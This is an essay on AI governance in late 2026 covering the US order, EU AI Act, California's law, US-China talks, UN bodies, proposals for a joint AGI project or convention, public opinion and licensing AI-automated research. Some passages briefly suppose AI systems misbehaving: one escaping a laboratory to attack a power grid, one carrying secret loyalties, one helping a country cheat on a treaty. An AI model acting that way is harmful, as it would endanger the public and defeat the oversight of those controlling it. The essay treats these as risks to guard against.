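Federal law gives the American government few regular powers over AI models. Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers give security agencies early access to their most capable systems. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that this access is voluntary and that officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch. Yet the government can act drastically, as it did in 2026 when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. It has no settled procedure for such action and no published test that companies can prepare for and courts can review.

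The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, examining the model and ordering the developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

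Most leading developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act, whereas a company that declined to sign the White House Accord would have no obligations under it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until as late as December 2027. The Act also has two large gaps, since it does not cover military AI and most of its duties on models start only when a company puts a model on the market.

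Among American states, California matters most because several frontier developers are based there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. They must also send that office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. The law protects employee whistleblowers. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

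California therefore turns a company's promise into a legal duty, but the penalty for breaking it is small, at most $1 million per violation. For the imaginary company that could earn $10 billion by releasing a model a year early, that is 0.01% of the gain. If the company had worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion.

Attorneys general can also sue. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it leads the industry in protecting younger users and wants to work with the states on common policies.

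| | White House Accord | EU AI Act | California's law | State suits against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | Six companies | Developers that offer large models in Europe | Large frontier developers | OpenAI |
| **To whom** | Their own boards | The European Commission | The state's emergency office and attorney general | Judges and juries |
| **For what** | Monitoring and controlling models | Serious risks from models on the market | Keeping published promises and reporting incidents | Alleged harm to users |
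| **By what standard** | Minimum standards that each company sets | The Act, with a code as guidance | The law and the company's own framework | State law |
| **With what consequences** | None in law | Fines and withdrawal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | Payments or court orders, if the states win |

Unlike any voluntary arrangement, a lawsuit lets lawyers demand internal messages, put executives under oath and show the results to a jury. But courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, and they may take years to decide. So although lawsuits are a good way to deal with a chatbot that endangers teenagers, they are a bad way to deal with irreversible harm.

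Congress could override many state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state rules for three years, which one safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House has proposed overriding state laws without creating a new regulator, as AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but in exchange would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models.

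The Senate's exchange could be worth making, because a national power to stop a dangerous model would protect people better than many state rules with small fines. But overriding the states without that power would remove existing duties without replacing them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

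Governments also have their own interests, since they want a lead over rival countries and their armed forces buy AI. In Davidson's account of a coup, the danger comes from the head of government. A law that let a president secretly stop or commandeer any model would reduce one risk but create another. Any power to block a model should therefore come with written reasons, a quick appeal to a court, and reports to legislators from more than one party.

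### Washington and Beijing

American, European and Chinese laws cannot stop developers outside their jurisdictions from training models, so the American and Chinese governments have to deal with each other. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

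Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements that followed.

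In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The agreement that Bessent described covers far more decisions, but there is no text that a diplomat could cite to hold either side to it.

Neither government is accountable to the other in Bovens's sense. Each can impose consequences, such as export controls, but they have no agreed standard for judging a breach. The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American power grid, a prompt call could persuade the American government that the Chinese government had not ordered the attack. Chinese officials could make that call only if the laboratory told them first, so the channel depends on reporting systems like the one the American task force is building.

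To verify a promise to limit AI training, each side would have to count the other's advanced chips, inspect its large data centres and satisfy itself that none were hidden. Nuclear inspection shows the limits of this approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report that a country has broken nuclear rules, but it can't make the country comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

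### The United Nations

The United Nations has a wider membership but less power. In August 2025 its General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, no more than two from any country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and others. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

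The panel can't enter a laboratory or demand a document, but it could still be valuable, as the UN's climate panel has been, by giving every government the same summary of the evidence. A health minister in Ghana who wants to know whether AI can help someone make a pathogen shouldn't have to rely on the company selling the AI. But AI's performance on a test can double while a survey about it is still open, so a chapter of an annual report may be out of date by the time the panel publishes it. Short updates after major results would help.

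The United States doesn't want the UN to do more. It cast one of the two votes against the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

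His worry about slow and rigid institutions is reasonable, but it counts more against a world regulator that approves every model than against inspectors with one narrow job. The main nuclear powers accepted international inspection of other countries' reactors because they wanted to know what was happening there, and the American government has the same reason to want foreign data centres inspected.

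### One shared project or one convention

In January 2026, Forethought published a series of papers on two ideas: an international project to build AGI and a convention to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

In the first, several governments would build the most powerful AI together instead of racing. Forethought takes as a model Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States founded it with ten other countries in 1964 and held about 61% of the votes, but major decisions needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5%. Other countries joined because a share in a working network was better than a small network of their own. The United States shared control because a global network needed their participation.

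An AGI project on these lines would begin with a treaty among countries that hold essential parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The treaty's members would pool money and computing power, hire existing companies to do much of the work, and agree on shares of the profits and votes. If the United States had 52% of the votes and major decisions needed two-thirds, it could block any decision but would need partners with about 15% more to launch a system.

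MacAskill suggests that the project could have the sole right to build systems able to automate AI research, while companies continued to build other advanced AI for medicine, education or forecasting. This limit is sensible because it applies the strictest control to the systems that could start an intelligence explosion. But it would be hard to enforce, since a model that writes excellent software for hospitals already has most of the skills needed to write software for AI laboratories.

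If three developers each create a chance of catastrophe, merging them into one shared project would end the race between them and replace three sites with a single well-guarded one. But it would also remove the rivals who could expose the project's mistakes or resist its leaders. If the project succeeded, its members might be able to dominate every other country. Forethought's researchers take this possibility seriously and consider whether such a project would in effect become a world government.

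Voting rules protect people only while the members obey them. A country whose soldiers guard the data centres could simply keep the model. Several measures would make that harder:

- Members could each hold part of the key that unlocks the model's weights, so that no one country could run it alone.
- Engineers from different countries could test the model for secret loyalties.
- The treaty could expire after a fixed period unless members renewed it, so that an emergency body didn't become permanent by default.
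- Countries outside could have guaranteed access and a share of the benefits.

None of these would be reliable against a superintelligent system that helped one member cheat. They would have to be in place, and tested by several governments, well before such a system existed.

Forethought's *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a convention that would concentrate less power. Governments would agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion was about to begin. When that sign appeared, the leading country would briefly pause development and invite other countries to negotiate treaties on the problems to come, such as new weapons, claims in space and the treatment of digital minds.

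Fifty countries wrote the United Nations Charter in San Francisco in two months, from late April to late June 1945. They finished so quickly partly because the great powers had drafted much of it the previous autumn. A convention on AI would need the same preparation, because if research were moving ten times faster than usual and didn't pause for the talks, two months of negotiation would allow 20 months of ordinary progress.

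The convention's weakness is that the leading country would have to pause when its lead was most valuable, relying on whoever judged that the warning sign had appeared. A future president might ignore the promise to pause. Even so, the convention is the better of the two to prepare first. Drafting treaties and agreeing on a warning sign require little of countries, and would be useful even if development stayed with separate companies. A shared project requires countries to give up control at the start, and is very hard to undo if it turns out to be badly governed.

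### What the public wants

Polls give fairly consistent results, though their questions differ and most of the good ones cover only Americans. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group concerned with American competitiveness, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

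Those answers are compatible, but they don't show whether people would still support the rules if China might move ahead as a result. The question about rules mentioned slower development but not that possibility. A respondent could sincerely want both safety and the lead, and politicians could cite whichever answer supported their position.

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of these, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults on superintelligence, and 64% wanted proof that it is safe before it is developed.

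Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries asked people how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, the two countries with the most capable models.

All these polls predate the autumn of 2026, and opinion may have changed since. They are good evidence that most Americans want more caution than self-policing offers. But few respondents have had reason to compare a licence with an audit, so the polls offer little support for any particular rule.

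Citizens' assemblies try to fill that gap. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population, and pay for them to spend several days with experts before voting on recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, when 60 people met over three weekends to advise on the European Union's approach. Politicians received their report but did not have to adopt any of it.

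Companies have run experiments as well. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, and about half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a research model on the public's principles. It later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the principles for its Claude 3 models. The public therefore changed a product slightly, but Anthropic chose the question, edited the results and decided which principle to keep.

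An assembly can influence national law when a government connects it to a decision, as Ireland's did. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended that Ireland relax its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed in May 2018. An assembly on AI could have similar influence if a legislature promised beforehand to vote on its recommendations within, say, 90 days and to explain any it rejected. This would also offer one way to meet the demands for public consent in *Magnifica Humanitas* and the Statement on Superintelligence, neither of which specifies a procedure.

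A citizens' assembly can say whether earlier cures are worth a 1% chance of disaster. It shouldn't decide technical matters, such as whether an evaluation was sound, because sixty people can't learn to judge that in three weekends.

### People without a vote

Future people can't join an assembly, so people alive today choose who speaks for them. Hungary created a commissioner for future generations in 2008 who could order a halt to activities that damaged the environment. Four years later, parliament merged the post into a weaker office. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006 and then let the position lapse. The Welsh commissioner, who has no veto, has lasted longer. These are only three cases, but they suggest that such posts are more likely to survive when they have little power to stop things.

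The best compromise may be to give a commissioner for future generations the power to delay an irreversible decision on AI for 60 days and to make ministers answer objections in public. The commissioner could then raise the interests of future people without making the decision for them. A cheaper method comes from the Japanese town of Yahaba, where officials asked some residents to argue as if they lived in 2060. Those residents were more willing to pay for repairs to the water system. Nobody can know whether they correctly guessed what people in 2060 will want, but they were at least asked to consider it.

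Countries without frontier developers can represent their own interests, but their bargaining power varies widely. The Netherlands can withhold chipmaking machines, and Taiwan can withhold chips. The European Union can close a market of about 450 million people. Kenya has none of these options, although Kenyan workers have labelled data for American models. Its best option is to act with other countries, for example by agreeing with the rest of the African Union on common conditions that companies must meet to sell AI to their governments. Intelsat is a precedent here too, because it let countries buy a share as small as 0.05% and take part in its meetings.

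Giving every country an equal vote on AI would be fairer between countries, but it would give Tuvalu as much say as India, and a dictatorship whose citizens never chose their delegate as much say as a democracy. A right to information and a share of the benefits are easier to defend than an equal veto, and more likely to win the consent of the countries that have the AI models.

### The candidates compared

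The ratings below are judgements about how things stood in December 2026, and a new law or treaty could change several of them quickly.

| | Developers | Governments | International bodies | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Best on the models. No special insight into acceptable risk | Growing, but dependent on what companies disclose | Good on published science. No right to inspect laboratories | Best on its own values. Little technical knowledge |
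| **Legitimacy** | Weak. Nobody outside elected them | Strong at home in a democracy, weak abroad | Broad, though many members are not democracies | Strongest, but it leaves out future people |
| **Conflict of interest** | Severe. They profit from going ahead | Serious. They want military and economic advantage, and some leaders want power | Members defend national interests | Milder. Voters may prefer benefits now to safety later |
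| **Reach** | Their own models, worldwide | Their own territory and market | Potentially global, in practice only willing members | Mostly national |
| **Speed** | Hours | Days in an emergency, years for a law | Usually years | Months for an assembly, years between elections |
| **Power to stop** | Immediate over their own models, none over rivals | Strong where a law provides it | Almost none without governments | Indirect, through elections and pressure |

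Developers know more than the public and can act faster, but they have less legitimacy, so it makes little sense to look for one body to decide everything. Governments are the hardest to do without, because nobody else can force a company to stop.

### Who should let AI do AI research

Suppose an American developer has a model that can do most of its researchers' work. The company doesn't plan to sell it. It wants to run 10,000 copies to design the next model, which would design its own successor. Of all the decisions a company might make about AI, this one is the most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

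Under present rules the company could probably decide alone, because it would not need permission from its directors, the EU, California or METR. Under the Accord, the company's directors would receive reports on the controls. The duties the EU imposes mostly start when a model reaches the market, and this one might never be released. California would eventually receive a summary of the risks, and METR might publish an assessment if the company had invited it in.

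The table suggests dividing the decision among several bodies. The developer should have a veto, since its engineers will see trouble first, but it shouldn't be able to go ahead on its own, because it would keep the gains from a decision that could harm everyone. An independent evaluator should check the evidence and send an unredacted report to a federal agency. The agency should then grant or refuse a licence, using a risk limit that Congress has set after hearing from a citizens' assembly. Judges and a bipartisan committee should see the same report, in case the government wants the model for itself. China and American allies should receive notice through the incident channel, without technical details, so that they don't mistake a sudden jump in ability for preparation for an attack.

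The agency could license a fixed amount of research progress. Licensing a fixed period would be a mistake, because if AI makes research ten times faster, a 90-day licence would cover about two and a half years of ordinary progress. A licence for six months' worth of ordinary progress would last 90 days at twice the normal speed and 18 days at ten times. Each renewal would require new tests, so the checks would become more frequent as research sped up.

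A developer would object that China won't wait. If research stopped for four reviews of three weeks each, the delay would be 12 weeks, a little under half of a six-month lead. That delay is significant but bearable. If the lead were only two months, the same reviews would use it up, and the United States would have to shorten them or persuade China to hold similar ones. How careful one country can be therefore depends partly on what its diplomats have already agreed.

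Deciding when to require the licence is also difficult, because companies hand research over to AI gradually. METR estimates that AI has already made Anthropic's research about twice as fast. A rule that applied only after full automation would come too late. Congress could instead require the licence once research reaches a set speed, such as three times the old pace, and have the outside evaluator measure it. Because the estimates are rough, the threshold should be well below the speed at which officials could no longer keep up.

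Passing such a law would take months at best. Until then, the six signatories of the Accord could allow only their independent directors to approve this decision, after reading the evaluator's report, and could publish the vote and the reasons for it. The board committees they aim to convene by 31 January could adopt that rule at their first meeting.
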